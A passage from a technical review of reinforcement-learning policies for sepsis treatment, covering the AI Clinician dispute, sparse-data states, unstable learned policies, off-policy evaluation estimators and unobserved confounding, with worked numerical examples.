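Raghu and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their second paper of 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Their network's doses resembled the doctors' for patients with SOFA scores up to 15, but not above that. They thought this was likely because very few data points came from such severe cases. Riachi and colleagues present this explanation alongside Gottesman's. The difference matters in practice because a bigger database would help if the problem is a shortage of very sick patients, but if doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, even ten thousand more would include very few who went untreated.

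### A reproduction and the developers' reply

The best-known example of undertreatment comes from an attempt to reproduce the AI Clinician. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) rebuilt it from the published description because the code wasn't yet available to them. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided the stays into one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. These patients were sicker than the original group, and 40 percent of them died. The best policy had an estimated value of 40, compared with roughly 15 to 20 for the doctors.

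The group then plotted the policy's hourly recommendations for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of the time, and the policy recommended no treatment. Their explanation, which resembles Gottesman's, is that treatment is associated with bad outcomes in the data, so the policy avoids treating the very sick. They also objected to the AI Clinician's evaluation method because it gave a high score to a policy of using no drugs.

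Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model trained on a small part of their data, so its behaviour was not evidence of how the AI Clinician behaves. They also defended their broader group of patients, arguing that when to start a treatment is one of the hardest decisions in medicine, and that a system can't learn this only from people who received the treatment. They called the patient in the plot a "cherry-picked" example. The doctors in that case had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which is very unusual and suggests that they were acting on something outside the data.

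The reply is right that one patient can't show how often a policy fails. Undertreatment may also not be the AI Clinician's typical fault, since on average it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. The plot shows only that a policy built by a similar method can have a much higher estimated value than the doctors' and still recommend nothing for a patient with dangerously low blood pressure.

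### The other 237 states

The developers' main evidence that their system avoids rare actions was that, in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended action. This does not account for the other 237 states.

However, a percentage is an awkward measure of evidence. An average state has about 260 recorded steps, so 5 percent is 13 steps. In a state with 1,000 steps it would be 50, a fair number, but in a state with 100 it would be five. Some of the 513 states may therefore have less evidence behind them than some of the 237. The count also doesn't show how many patients pass through each state.

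In their replication, Ji and colleagues picked out the 100 states in which doctors had chosen the policy's recommended action least often. On average, doctors had chosen it 1.5 percent of the time, or 6.4 times per state, while they had chosen the most common action in the same state 154.5 times. These 100 states account for 26.2 percent of all the steps in the training data, so the policy's advice often rested on only a few examples.

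Those figures also imply that the 100 states have roughly 430 steps each, about twice the average in that replication. This happens because the five-count rule sets a fixed minimum, which makes it more lenient about unusual doses in states with more patients. In a state with 430 steps, an action passes if doctors chose it a little over 1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent in a state with 50 steps.

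The policy also consistently favored more treatment. In 99 of the 100 states, the doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor. The policy recommended one in 87 of them, and in 49 it recommended a dose from the upper half of the range. If these recommendations are wrong, the error is too much treatment for patients who are not especially ill.

One of these cases was a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. For patients in her state, doctors most often gave no vasopressor and roughly 30 mL of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep a drip open. They made this choice about a quarter of the time. The policy recommended 848 mL and a moderate dose of vasopressor. Her notes recorded signs of fluid in the lungs, and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid, so the recommended doses would probably have made her worse. She went home in good condition five days after the operation.

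The recommendation is based on six patients, all of whom survived. Of the 161 patients who received the most common treatment, 148 (92 percent) survived. If the larger doses made no difference, there would still be a 60 percent chance that all six survived.

Statistical checks can miss an error like this. Liu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each action's value by bootstrapping, retraining their model on 100 redrawn samples of patients. They attribute most of the uncertainty to actions that doctors seldom took. But they also note that it shrinks when the few recorded outcomes agree, and that the method can't detect a coincidence in the original data. If all six patients survived, every redrawn sample that includes any of them will show 100 percent survival for that dose. Because the raw survival rate doesn't vary across those samples, the estimate most inflated by chance can look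 like the most certain one in the table.

Some states have so little data that no action has at least five examples. In the replication, the policy defaults to no treatment in these states. A doctor couldn't distinguish this default, which is written into the code, from a recommendation of no treatment based on hundreds of similar patients.

The advice in the 237 states may still be right. Komorowski and colleagues argue that doctors are not a gold standard and that an algorithm may find treatment patterns that are new or infrequent. That hope is reasonable, since a system that only repeated common practice would be of little use. But the less often doctors have used a treatment, the less evidence the records contain about whether it works, so the recommendations that depart most from common practice have the weakest support.

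### Different runs, different doses

If random error decides many of the recommendations, a fresh run of the same method should produce different ones. Gottesman and colleagues tested this by grouping their patients into 100 clusters and learning a policy, then repeating the process four times from different random starting points. The later policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent (±5) of treatment choices. When they used 200 clusters instead, agreement with the original 100-cluster policy fell to 14 percent (±2). Two policies that picked uniformly at random from 25 actions would agree 4 percent of the time.

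With 100 clusters, their data would supply an average of about 100 steps for each combination of state and action, ten times as many as the AI Clinician has. So the low agreement can't come only from combinations with no data. Each run also places the boundaries between states differently, which groups different patients together. The drop to 14 percent combines the effects of more clusters and a new random start, which the test can't separate because it didn't compare 200-cluster policies with one another.

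This is compatible with the finding by Choudhary and colleagues that their 30 versions of the sepsis model did not differ significantly in their properties. Models can have similar overall survival rates while recommending different doses for the same patient, particularly if many doses have nearly equal estimated values. The minimum of 20 cases may also have made the 30 versions more consistent.

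In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained deep Q-networks, which don't use clusters, on records of 7,956 sepsis patients, changing only the random numbers that set each network's starting point. The resulting policies had similar estimated values but noticeably different patterns of vasopressor use. The policies varied even more when the reward depended on long-term outcomes instead of hour-by-hour changes in prognosis. If policies recommend different doses but have the same estimated value, that value can't be used to choose between them.

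A possible reason is that the records contain little information about the effects of dosing. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested whether knowing what doctors gave improves predictions of how the severity of a patient's sepsis will change, and their preliminary results showed no significant improvement. They suggest that doctors' choices vary too little to have a measurable effect. Alternatively, moderate changes in dose may have small effects, which would fit the results of trials comparing restrictive and liberal fluid. Either way, the true differences between many actions are hard to detect in the data, so chance strongly affects which one ranks first.

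### Whether doses diverge most for rare patients

Researchers often suggest that learned policies depart furthest from doctors' practice where data are scarcest. Most of the evidence comes from comparing doses by severity of illness. Two newer comparisons add to the studies already described. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* looks at states close to death, and *Smart Imitator* at low, medium and high SOFA scores.

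| Study | Advice for the sickest patients, compared with doctors | Advice for less ill patients, compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, second 2017 paper | Different above a SOFA score of 15 | Similar, with few vasopressors |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Minimal treatment at very high SOFA scores | Not compared |
| Lu and colleagues | Rarely the maximum doses that doctors commonly gave | Vasopressors 5 to 7 times as often at SOFA scores below 5 |
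| Liu and colleagues | In septic shock, the largest fluid volumes more often and the highest vasopressor doses less often | Without sepsis, middling fluid volumes more often |
| *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* | Vasopressors consistently near death, where doctors gave them about 40 percent of the time | Not compared |
| *Smart Imitator* | Both treatments, as doctors gave, with more vasopressor | The same trend as doctors, with more vasopressor |

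Some policies recommend less treatment for the sickest patients than doctors gave, and others recommend more. Chance errors could produce this disagreement, but so could differences in the studies' rewards, algorithms and groups of patients. Doctors' use of vasopressors fell sharply in the last ten hours of patients' lives, perhaps because they had decided to stop treatment, and this may partly explain the gap between the policies and the doctors near death.

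Severity is also a poor proxy for the amount of data. Patients with low SOFA scores are plentiful, yet Lu and colleagues found some of their largest discrepancies in this group. Doctors seldom give vasopressors to mildly ill patients, so the group contains few examples of the treatment. The well-populated states in Ji's replication likewise have many patients but few examples of the treatment.

The link between having few similar patients and recommending doses far from those clinicians gave is therefore mostly an inference. Raghu and colleagues proposed scarce data as the likely reason for their results above a SOFA score of 15 and advised against relying on their model for those patients, but they didn't test this explanation. In their first paper of 2017, they had pooled patients of all severities and warned only that results were less reliable where recommended and actual doses were far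 apart. Gottesman's explanation about the missing untreated patients is also inferred from the result. Lu and colleagues suggest that their networks' harmful advice may have come from extrapolating beyond the data, and perhaps also from failing to account for how ill patients were.

Ji and colleagues come closest to measuring this, because they counted the cases behind each recommendation. They selected states in which doctors had rarely chosen the recommended action, so the policy was bound to disagree with common practice there. Their informative findings are how few cases there were, how large a share of the data these states cover, and how consistently the policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors usually gave.

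Festor and colleagues instead measured the uncertainty of the estimates. Using a model adapted from the AI Clinician, they trained a network to separate uncertainty due to limited data from the ordinary unpredictability of patients. Uncertainty due to limited data was high only in states with few visits. They also tested this with a simulated agent that had to cross a grid of 49 squares. When they removed nearly all the training examples from the central square, the estimated uncertainty there went up. A similar experiment on sepsis records would remove most of the patients from a well-covered group, retrain the policy, and check whether its doses for that group moved away from the doctors'.

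## How a policy is scored without treating anyone

Off-policy evaluation is meant to catch the errors described so far before a policy reaches patients, but the records show only what happened after the doses that doctors gave.

There are two basic ways to score a policy without treating anyone. One gives more weight to the patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. The other uses a model to predict what would have happened if doctors had followed the policy.

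### Reweighting the recorded patients

Importance sampling, the first approach, starts from the probability of a patient's whole recorded history H. Under a policy π, that probability is

P(H | π) = P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₁, a₁, s₂) × π(a₂|s₂) × T(s₂, a₂, s₃) × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, and T is the probability of moving to the next state. Write π₁ for the new policy and π₀ for the clinicians' policy, and divide the history's probability under π₁ by its probability under π₀. The starting state and all the T terms cancel, because a patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it. Only the choices of action remain:

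ρ = [π₁(a₁|s₁) / π₀(a₁|s₁)] × [π₁(a₂|s₂) / π₀(a₂|s₂)] × … 

Let G be the patient's total discounted reward. The value of the new policy is the sum of P(H | π₁) × G over all possible histories, which equals the sum of P(H | π₀) × ρ × G. The records are a sample of histories under π₀, so averaging ρ × G over the *n* recorded patients estimates the new policy's value:

V = (1/n) × Σ ρG

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state with one decision left. Doctors gave 80 of them dose A and 20 dose B, and 16 of the 20 who got B survived. To score a policy that always gives B, we weight each patient who got B by 1/0.2, or 5, and each patient who got A by 0. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the estimate is 5 × 16 / 100, or 0.8, which is the survival rate among the 20 patients who got B.

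The ratios multiply over several steps. Suppose the imaginary woman with pneumonia has three recorded actions, which doctors choose with probabilities 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 in the states she was in. If the new policy would certainly have chosen all three, she counts as 4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20 patients. If it would have chosen differently even once, she doesn't count at all.

The method needs no model of the disease, and its estimate is right on average if three conditions hold. Doctors must sometimes have chosen every action that the new policy would choose, the probabilities π₀ must be correct, and the state must include whatever influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Even then, individual estimates can vary widely. If the woman and one other survivor with a weight of 20 were the only matches in a sample of 20 patients, the estimated survival rate would be 200 percent. Jiang and Li (2015),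 in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the variance can easily grow exponentially with the number of steps. When Gottesman and colleagues tried unweighted estimators on sepsis records, the results were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100.

*Weighted* importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

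V = Σ ρG / Σ ρ

In the last example this gives 100 percent instead of 200, which is at least possible but still depends on two people. The result always lies between the worst and best outcomes in the sample, and it varies less. It is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the number of patients grows.

The *per-decision* form weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point:

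V = (1/n) × Σ (ρ₁r₁ + γρ₂r₂ + γ²ρ₃r₃ + …)

where ρₜ is the product of the ratios up to step *t*. A reward at the second step can't depend on a dose given at the fifth, so leaving out the later ratios reduces the variance without adding bias. Dividing by the average weight at each step gives a weighted version. However, the AI Clinician's only reward comes at the end of the stay. For such a reward the product includes every step, and the per-decision form gains nothing.

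All these estimators also need the probability that clinicians would choose each action, which medical records don't include. Researchers estimate it by counting how often doctors chose each action in each state or by training a model to predict the choice. Small errors in these estimates multiply with each step of treatment. If a model puts the probability of each recorded action at 0.4 when it is really 0.5, a patient whose treatment matches the policy for 13 steps gets about 18 times the weight she should. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) reports that deep neural networks gave badly calibrated probabilities on sepsis data, meaning that the predicted probabilities didn't match how often doctors chose the actions. A simpler method, which looks up what doctors did for the most similar recorded patients, gave better-calibrated probabilities and better evaluations.

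### Predicting instead of reweighting

A model-based estimate uses transition probabilities and rewards learned from the records. The researcher calculates the new policy's value in the model with the Bellman equation, or simulates patients under the policy and averages their rewards. Every record helps to build the model, so the estimate varies little from sample to sample. But errors in the model bias the estimate, and the size of that bias is hard to measure.

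Gottesman and colleagues saw a large bias of this kind. With their discount of 0.95 per step, a survivor's reward of +100 shrinks to about 51 after 13 steps, the average stay in their data. Yet the model's estimate of their learned policy's value was about 70. A value that high would require every patient to survive and stays to be about half as long. One likely reason is that the model was built from the same training data as the policy, so a dose that looked good by luck during training looked just as good in the evaluation.

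*Fitted Q-evaluation* learns the value of the new policy's actions directly, without modelling how patients change. It starts with all values at zero and repeatedly fits a function to the target

Q(s, a) = r + γ × Σ π₁(a′|s′) × Q(s′, a′)

where r and s′ are the recorded reward and next state. Q-learning has the same structure but uses the best action at the next step, whereas fitted Q-evaluation uses the action that the policy under test would choose. The average value of that policy's choices in patients' first states is its score. The variance is low again, but where the policy recommends a dose that the records hardly contain, the function has to extrapolate.

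The *doubly robust* estimator combines prediction with reweighting. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρ × [rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the hats mark a model's predictions and ρ is here the ratio for that step alone. The first term is the prediction, and the second corrects it by the weighted difference between what happened and what the model expected. In the example with 100 patients, suppose a model predicts 90 percent survival on dose B. That would mean 18 survivors among the 20, but there were 16. The correction is 5 × (16 − 18) / 100, or −0.1, which brings the estimate back to 0.8.

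Jiang and Li prove that this estimator is unbiased even with a poor model, provided the probabilities for the clinicians' choices are correct. A good model makes it vary less than importance sampling. The name refers to a related property, which is that when both the model and the ratios are estimated, either can be wrong as long as the other is right. But if the policy always gives one dose and the doctor gave another, the ratio is zero and the correction vanishes, leaving only the model's prediction from that step on. When the only reward comes at the end, a patient's survival or death enters the correction only if every dose she received matched the policy's.

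| Estimator | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | None if its three conditions hold | Very high over many steps |
| Weighted importance sampling | Some, shrinking with more patients | Lower, but high when few patients match |
| Per-decision importance sampling | As above, depending on whether it is weighted | Lower if rewards arrive during the stay |
| Model-based | Unknown, from errors in the model | Low |
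| Fitted Q-evaluation | Unknown, from poor fit and extrapolation | Low |
| Doubly robust | None if the clinicians' probabilities are right | Depends on the quality of the model |

### Softening to 99 and 1 percent

The AI Clinician recommends exactly one action in each state, so a patient's weight drops to zero the first time her doctor does something else. To avoid this, the developers scored a *softened* version of the policy, which takes the recommended action 99 percent of the time and splits the remaining 1 percent evenly among the other 24 actions. Each of those actions then has a probability of about 0.0004, so no patient's weight is exactly zero. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as common practice and consider the softened policy's value usually close enough to the original's. Over 13 steps, though, the softened policy would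 take an action other than the recommended one at least once in about 12 percent of stays.

Softening has less effect than it seems to. A single disagreement still reduces a patient's weight by a factor of 0.99 / 0.0004, or roughly 2,400. Weights also grow quickly with the length of the stay. If doctors chose each recorded action with probability 0.2, then in the simple weighted formula, a patient who stayed 13 steps and whose treatment differed from the policy once would count as much as 750 patients who stayed four steps and whose treatment matched it throughout.

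The *effective sample size* shows how many patients in practice determine the estimate. A standard formula for it is

n_eff = (Σ ρ)² / Σ ρ²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal. For the 13-step patient and the 750 four-step ones, it is about 4, so the estimate is about as reliable as an average over four patients, even though all 751 have a weight above zero.

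### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues measured how bad the problem is for sepsis. They grouped MIMIC-III patients into 750 states, as the AI Clinician does, and learned a policy from 80 percent of the patients. They scored it on the other 20 percent and repeated this for 50 random splits. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in each test set had received the policy's recommended action at every step and so kept a weight above zero.

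| Policy under test | Patients with weight, of 3,855 | Their average stay in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |
| Doctors' most common action in each state | 167 | 6 |
| All patients, for comparison | 3,855 | 13 |

A policy with a single recommendation per state can't do much better than the second row. Even a policy that always did what doctors most often do would give zero weight to about 96 percent of the patients. The 25 and the 167 are counts of patients with weights above zero, but those weights are unequal, so the estimate effectively depends on even fewer patients.

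The matching patients also had short stays, because longer stays give doctor and policy more chances to disagree. If the two agree 60 percent of the time, independently at each step, 13 percent of four-step stays match throughout, but only about 0.13 percent of 13-step stays do. A score based on exact matches therefore describes mostly patients who soon either left intensive care or died. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, a 2019 paper, later used this result as a warning.

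The group also compared four policies: the learned policy, the doctors' policy, random treatment, and no treatment. The weighted doubly robust estimator seemed to favour the learned policy. The weighted per-decision estimator, which uses no model, gave a wider range of estimates and showed no advantage. The advantage may have come from the model, because the doubly robust estimator uses the model's predictions, which were much too optimistic.

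### How giving nothing can win

Of the four policies, never treating anyone scored best under the model-free estimator. Only patients who received no fluid or vasopressor at any step match that policy, and they were less ill to begin with.

Importance sampling is supposed to correct for such differences. If only one in a hundred severely ill patients went untreated, that patient should count as a hundred. But this correction is impossible when the records contain no untreated severely ill patients. Suppose a hospital has 100 mildly ill patients, of whom 95 survive, and 100 severely ill ones, of whom 50 survive. Doctors leave 60 of the mildly ill patients untreated, and 57 of them live. They treat every severely ill patient. The doctors' policy then scores 72.5 percent survival, while the no-treatment policy scores 95 percent because its score comes entirely from mildly ill patients. If only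 10 percent of the severely ill patients would survive untreated, the no-treatment policy's true survival rate is about 52.5 percent.

A dispute over the AI Clinician concerned this problem. Jeter and colleagues noticed that, in the developers' own results, a zero-drug policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They wrote that this "does not pass the smell test." They argued that the doctors' score includes every patient who died despite good care, while the AI policy's score nearly ignores patients whose treatment differed from what the policy recommended. A policy could therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors on the hardest cases and agreeing with them on stable patients who need no treatment.

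Komorowski and colleagues replied that the zero-drug score covers only the healthiest patients and so can't be compared with the other two. They denied that the AI Clinician's policy benefits in the same way. It recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them, so the doctors' policy is closer to zero-drug. They argued that if a bias towards healthy patients were strong, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend nothing. They added that when doctor and policy disagree, the records contain little evidence about either choice, whichever was wrong.

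The reply explains the zero-drug result correctly. The team used importance sampling only after policy iteration had fixed each model's doses, to choose the best of the 500 models. Jeter and colleagues were therefore mistaken to write as if it had shaped the AI Clinician's training, and to suggest that the AI Clinician learned to avoid the hard cases. Choosing a model this way could still favour one whose few matching patients happened to do well.

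But the reply doesn't settle whether the AI policy's score has the same flaw. That depends less on how often the policy recommends drugs than on which patients get the most weight in the score. In the eRI data, doctors and the policy agreed on vasopressors mainly when both chose none, so a policy that recommends many vasopressors can still get its score largely from patients who never received any. Publishing the weights and how ill the heavily weighted patients were would have answered the question.

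### Why almost any policy produces a U

The developers also supported the AI Clinician with a plot that doesn't involve importance sampling. For each patient, they took the average difference between the dose given and the dose recommended, and plotted mortality against it. Mortality was lowest where the difference was near zero and rose on both sides. This U shape seems to show that patients do best when doctors follow the policy.

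Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for their learned policy, a policy that picks doses at random, and a policy that never treats. The curves looked very similar, and those for vasopressors were indistinguishable.

The no-treatment policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the difference between the given and recommended doses is the dose the patient received. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so mortality rises with this difference even if the drug does no harm.

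The random policy gives a similar curve because of how the method divides doses into levels. The AI Clinician's first four fluid levels all lie at or below 530 mL, while its plot extends to 1,200 mL in each direction. A random choice falls in one of those four levels 80 percent of the time. If a very sick patient received 1,500 mL, the plot then shows an excess of at least 970 mL. For most patients, the horizontal axis therefore shows roughly the dose given, shifted slightly. The exceptions are patients for whom the policy recommends the top level. A learned policy may reserve that level for very sick patients, which would help to raise mortality on the other side of the U.

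Averaging causes another problem, which Komorowski and colleagues pointed out themselves. A patient who received a litre more than the policy recommended at one step and a litre less at another has an average difference of zero, so counts as having followed the policy exactly. They drew a second version that adds up the differences regardless of direction. This fixes the averaging problem, but dose is still linked to severity.

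### What a score of 84.5 means in deaths

The earlier estimate that the AI Clinician's score implies at most about 2 percent mortality rests on a short formula. With a discounted reward of ±100, if a fraction *m* of patients die and every stay lasts T steps, the value is

V = 100 × γᵀ × (1 − 2m)

Gottesman and colleagues give an equivalent formula and apply it to their own policies. The following calculation for the AI Clinician is rough, and its developers did not report it.

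Take γ as 0.99 and T as 13, the average stay in Gottesman's data. Then γᵀ is about 0.878, and a score of 84.5 gives

1 − 2m = 84.5 / 87.8 = 0.963, so m ≈ 0.019

or about 2 percent mortality. At the actual rate of 16.4 percent the formula gives a value of 59, close to the doctors' 56.9, so it works reasonably well where the answer is known.

The calculation assumes that all stays are equally long, whether or not the patient survives, and that the policy wouldn't change their length. It also takes the 13 steps from a different database. These simplifications don't explain the implausible score. With 14.4 steps, the average that Komorowski and colleagues report for their own data, implied mortality falls to about 1 percent. Ignoring the discount raises it to just under 8 percent, which is still less than half the real figure.

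The lower quartile of the bootstrap estimates for the AI policy was 84.3. In a second run, in which the team delayed some laboratory results by four hours, the median was 85.1 and the upper quartile 86.0. These figures match what a single survivor contributes when the reward is discounted 17, 16 and 15 times. Because the figures are rounded, the match isn't proof, but it suggests that one or a few long-staying survivors dominated many of the redrawn samples. The doctors' score of 56.9, by contrast, reflects ordinary survival in the whole group. If this reading is right, the gap between the two scores is very weak evidence about the doses.

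### What better estimators achieve

Researchers have since moved towards fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust methods, and some evidence supports the change. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, none of them medical, where the researchers could run each policy to find its true value. No method was consistently best. Fitted Q-evaluation came within 10 percent of the best result in 23.7 percent of conditions, a hybrid built on it in 30 percent, and the best importance-sampling method in 4.7 percent.

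This advice is hard to apply to sepsis because different features of the problem favour different methods. Limited data, a policy that differs greatly from the doctors', and poorly known probabilities of the clinicians' treatment choices all favour direct methods such as fitted Q-evaluation. But hybrid methods do much better when the state leaves out important information, as a sepsis state almost certainly does. All of the methods do worse when stays are long.

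Tang and Wiens tested four estimators on a simulated sepsis task and found that fitted Q-evaluation ranked candidate policies best. It was also slow, so they suggest using a faster estimator to discard weak candidates first. A good ranking helps in choosing a policy, but it doesn't show that the top policy is better than doctors, because every score could be too high.

On real records, the estimators can disagree even about the doctors. Purwanti and Hasya Puspa Kasih (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, scored a learned policy and the clinicians' policy in three ways:

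| Estimator | Learned policy | Clinicians' policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

All three methods favour the learned policy. But the value of the clinicians' policy is the average reward in the records, so methods that measure the same thing should agree on it. Their estimates differ by about 9 points, many times the advantage they report for the learned policy. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The rankings of policies changed with the evaluation measure and the reward, and random policies sometimes beat the learned ones.

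A policy that gives several actions a substantial probability is easier to score, since more patients keep a useful weight. Pei and colleagues designed their language-model policy with this in mind. They can calculate its exact probability for each of the 25 actions, including the effect of choosing among sampled proposals. Very large ratios can still occur, so they cap them ("clipping"), which reduces variance but adds some bias. They had to cap fewer ratios than for a policy that always took the action with the highest estimated value. Their reported gain over clinicians comes from a doubly robust estimate, and fitted Q-evaluation gave a consistent result. This is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because both methods use value functions fitted to the same kind of records and can share errors.

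Newer estimators can also give narrower intervals by making further assumptions. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it, using a total based on SOFA scores in which lower is better. A standard estimator gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with widely overlapping 95 percent intervals. An estimator that allows for actions hidden from the data gave 62.1 and 68.6, and the intervals no longer overlapped. This ranking makes more clinical sense than the one in Gottesman's test, where the no-treatment policy came out ahead. But its precision depends on assumptions about the hidden actions that can't be checked from the records.

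Researchers can compare an estimate of a policy's value with the true value in a simulation, but not with data from real patients. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) describes a test on 13,943 MIMIC-III sepsis patients in which the researchers hid between 20 and 80 percent of the rewards from their estimator. They compared its results with a fitted Q-evaluation that used all the rewards, which is itself an estimate.

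## How information missing from the record makes a policy confidently wrong

An *unobserved confounder* can make any method of scoring a policy from old records go wrong. It is something missing from the data that influenced both the doctor's decisions and the patient's outcome.

An unrecorded influence is harmless if it affects only treatment, such as one doctor's habit of giving more fluid. It becomes a problem when a doctor gives more fluid because of something she noticed about the patient, since what she noticed may also affect whether the patient lives.

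### What the records leave out

A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and struggling to breathe, or hear from a nurse that he is worse than an hour ago. Little of this becomes a number in a database. Frailty is also missing from the record. Two 80-year-olds can have the same blood pressure and lactate even though one was gardening last week and the other has been bedridden for a year. Their doctors may well treat them differently, and their chances of survival differ whatever the treatment.

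Doctors also consider *goals of care*, meaning what the patient wants treatment to achieve, and limits on treatment. A patient may have refused dialysis, or the team may have capped the norepinephrine dose. A cap lowers the dose in patients who are likely to die anyway, so it can make low doses look more dangerous than they are.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives unrecorded illnesses as another example of missing information. Emergency patients often have no earlier file at the hospital, and undiagnosed heart failure can delay the recognition of sepsis and therefore the first antibiotics. Treatments outside the policy's control can also be confounders. If doctors who start vasopressors early also tend to give antibiotics early, an algorithm with data on only the vasopressors will attribute the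 effects of both treatments to them.

Some of this information is in the database but not in the state. The notes in MIMIC-III may mention frailty or a limit on treatment, but the AI Clinician used only numerical variables.

No statistical test can show that the data include every confounder. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking expert clinicians whether the state lacks anything important for the decision.

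### A drug that helps everyone and looks harmful

Suppose 100 patients share one recorded state, but 50 of them are severely ill in a way that their doctors can see and the record doesn't show. Vasopressors cut mortality from 80 to 60 percent in the severe group and from 20 to 10 percent in the others. Doctors give vasopressors to 40 of the severe patients and 10 of the others.

| Group | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
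|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 24 | 10 | 8 |
| Others | 10 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| All, as recorded | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

An algorithm using only the bottom row estimates that the drug raises mortality by 18 percentage points, so it learns to withhold the drug. Treating none of the 100 patients would lead to 50 deaths, compared with 35 if all were treated. Mortality under the policy would therefore be 50 percent, not the predicted 32 percent.

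A larger database makes the wrong estimate look more certain. With 100 patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drug's apparent harm runs from about −1 to 37 points. That includes zero, so a careful analyst might still hesitate. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, the interval runs from about 16 to 20. The true effect, a *reduction* of 15 points, is outside both intervals.

The safeguards against small samples don't help either, because each option has 50 examples. Importance sampling produces the same error. Doctors treated half the patients in this state, so each treated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimated mortality for always treating is 50 percent. If the record included severity, the weights would be 1/0.8, or 1.25, for treated patients in the severe group and 1/0.2, or 5, for those in the other group. The estimate would then be (24 × 1.25 + 1 × 5) / 100,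 which is the correct 35 percent.

Hidden severity of this kind may be one reason Gottesman and colleagues saw minimal treatment recommended for patients with very high SOFA scores. But confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is, as it would if doctors withheld vasopressors from frail patients who were likely to die anyway.

### When doctors stop treatment

The AI Clinician's developers excluded patients who had come off vasopressors and died within a day of the end of their data. They did this to remove one confounder, the decision to stop futile treatment.

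Suppose doctors stop vasopressors in 20 patients shortly before the data end. Twelve are recovering, but one of them dies unexpectedly the same day. The other eight are dying, and their doctors have switched to comfort care. In the raw data, nine of the 20 die, so stopping the drug looks very dangerous. The exclusion is meant to remove the eight comfort-care patients, but it also removes the unexpected death because it relies on when patients died rather than why their doctors stopped the drug. None of the remaining 11 patients die, so stopping appears perfectly safe.

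It also misses many limits on treatment. The data still include patients who never received vasopressors because they had declined intensive treatment, patients who died on a dose their doctors had decided not to raise, and patients whose doctors turned off the ventilator but left the vasopressor running. The data stop about two days after the onset of sepsis, while the reward depends on survival to 90 days. If doctors withdraw treatment on day six and the patient dies, the death still counts against the doses given in the first two days.

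A value-based method may learn that stopping vasopressors is deadly, whereas an algorithm that imitates doctors may learn to stop them in anyone who looks like a dying patient. Ren and Liao (2026) call this "toxic mimicry" in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, and argue that the usual measures, prediction error and fitted Q-evaluation, can't detect it. A model that copies withdrawal predicts the records well, so its prediction error makes it look better. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a policy's value from the same confounded records.

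One audit artificially changes a patient's readings and checks whether the recommended dose moves in the direction that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines imply. It was applied to two models trained on MIMIC-III. One, a decision transformer, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose. The other, which combined restrictions on its actions, reweighting of patients, and conservative training, responded consistently with the guidelines.

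A model that imitated doctors withdrawing treatment from dying patients would lower the vasopressor dose as lactate rises, since lactate is often high in these patients. A shortage of patients with very high lactate could have the same effect, so the falling dose doesn't prove that the model learned from withdrawal. The audit is also a fairly weak test, because doctors adjust vasopressors mainly to blood pressure, and a model can raise the dose when lactate rises and still recommend the wrong amount.

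### Replaying patients under the new policy

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses a simulator to show how missing information misleads evaluation, and proposes a way to find the cases responsible. The simulator tracks each patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose more likely to fluctuate. Patients go home when all four vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and they die if three or more are abnormal at once.

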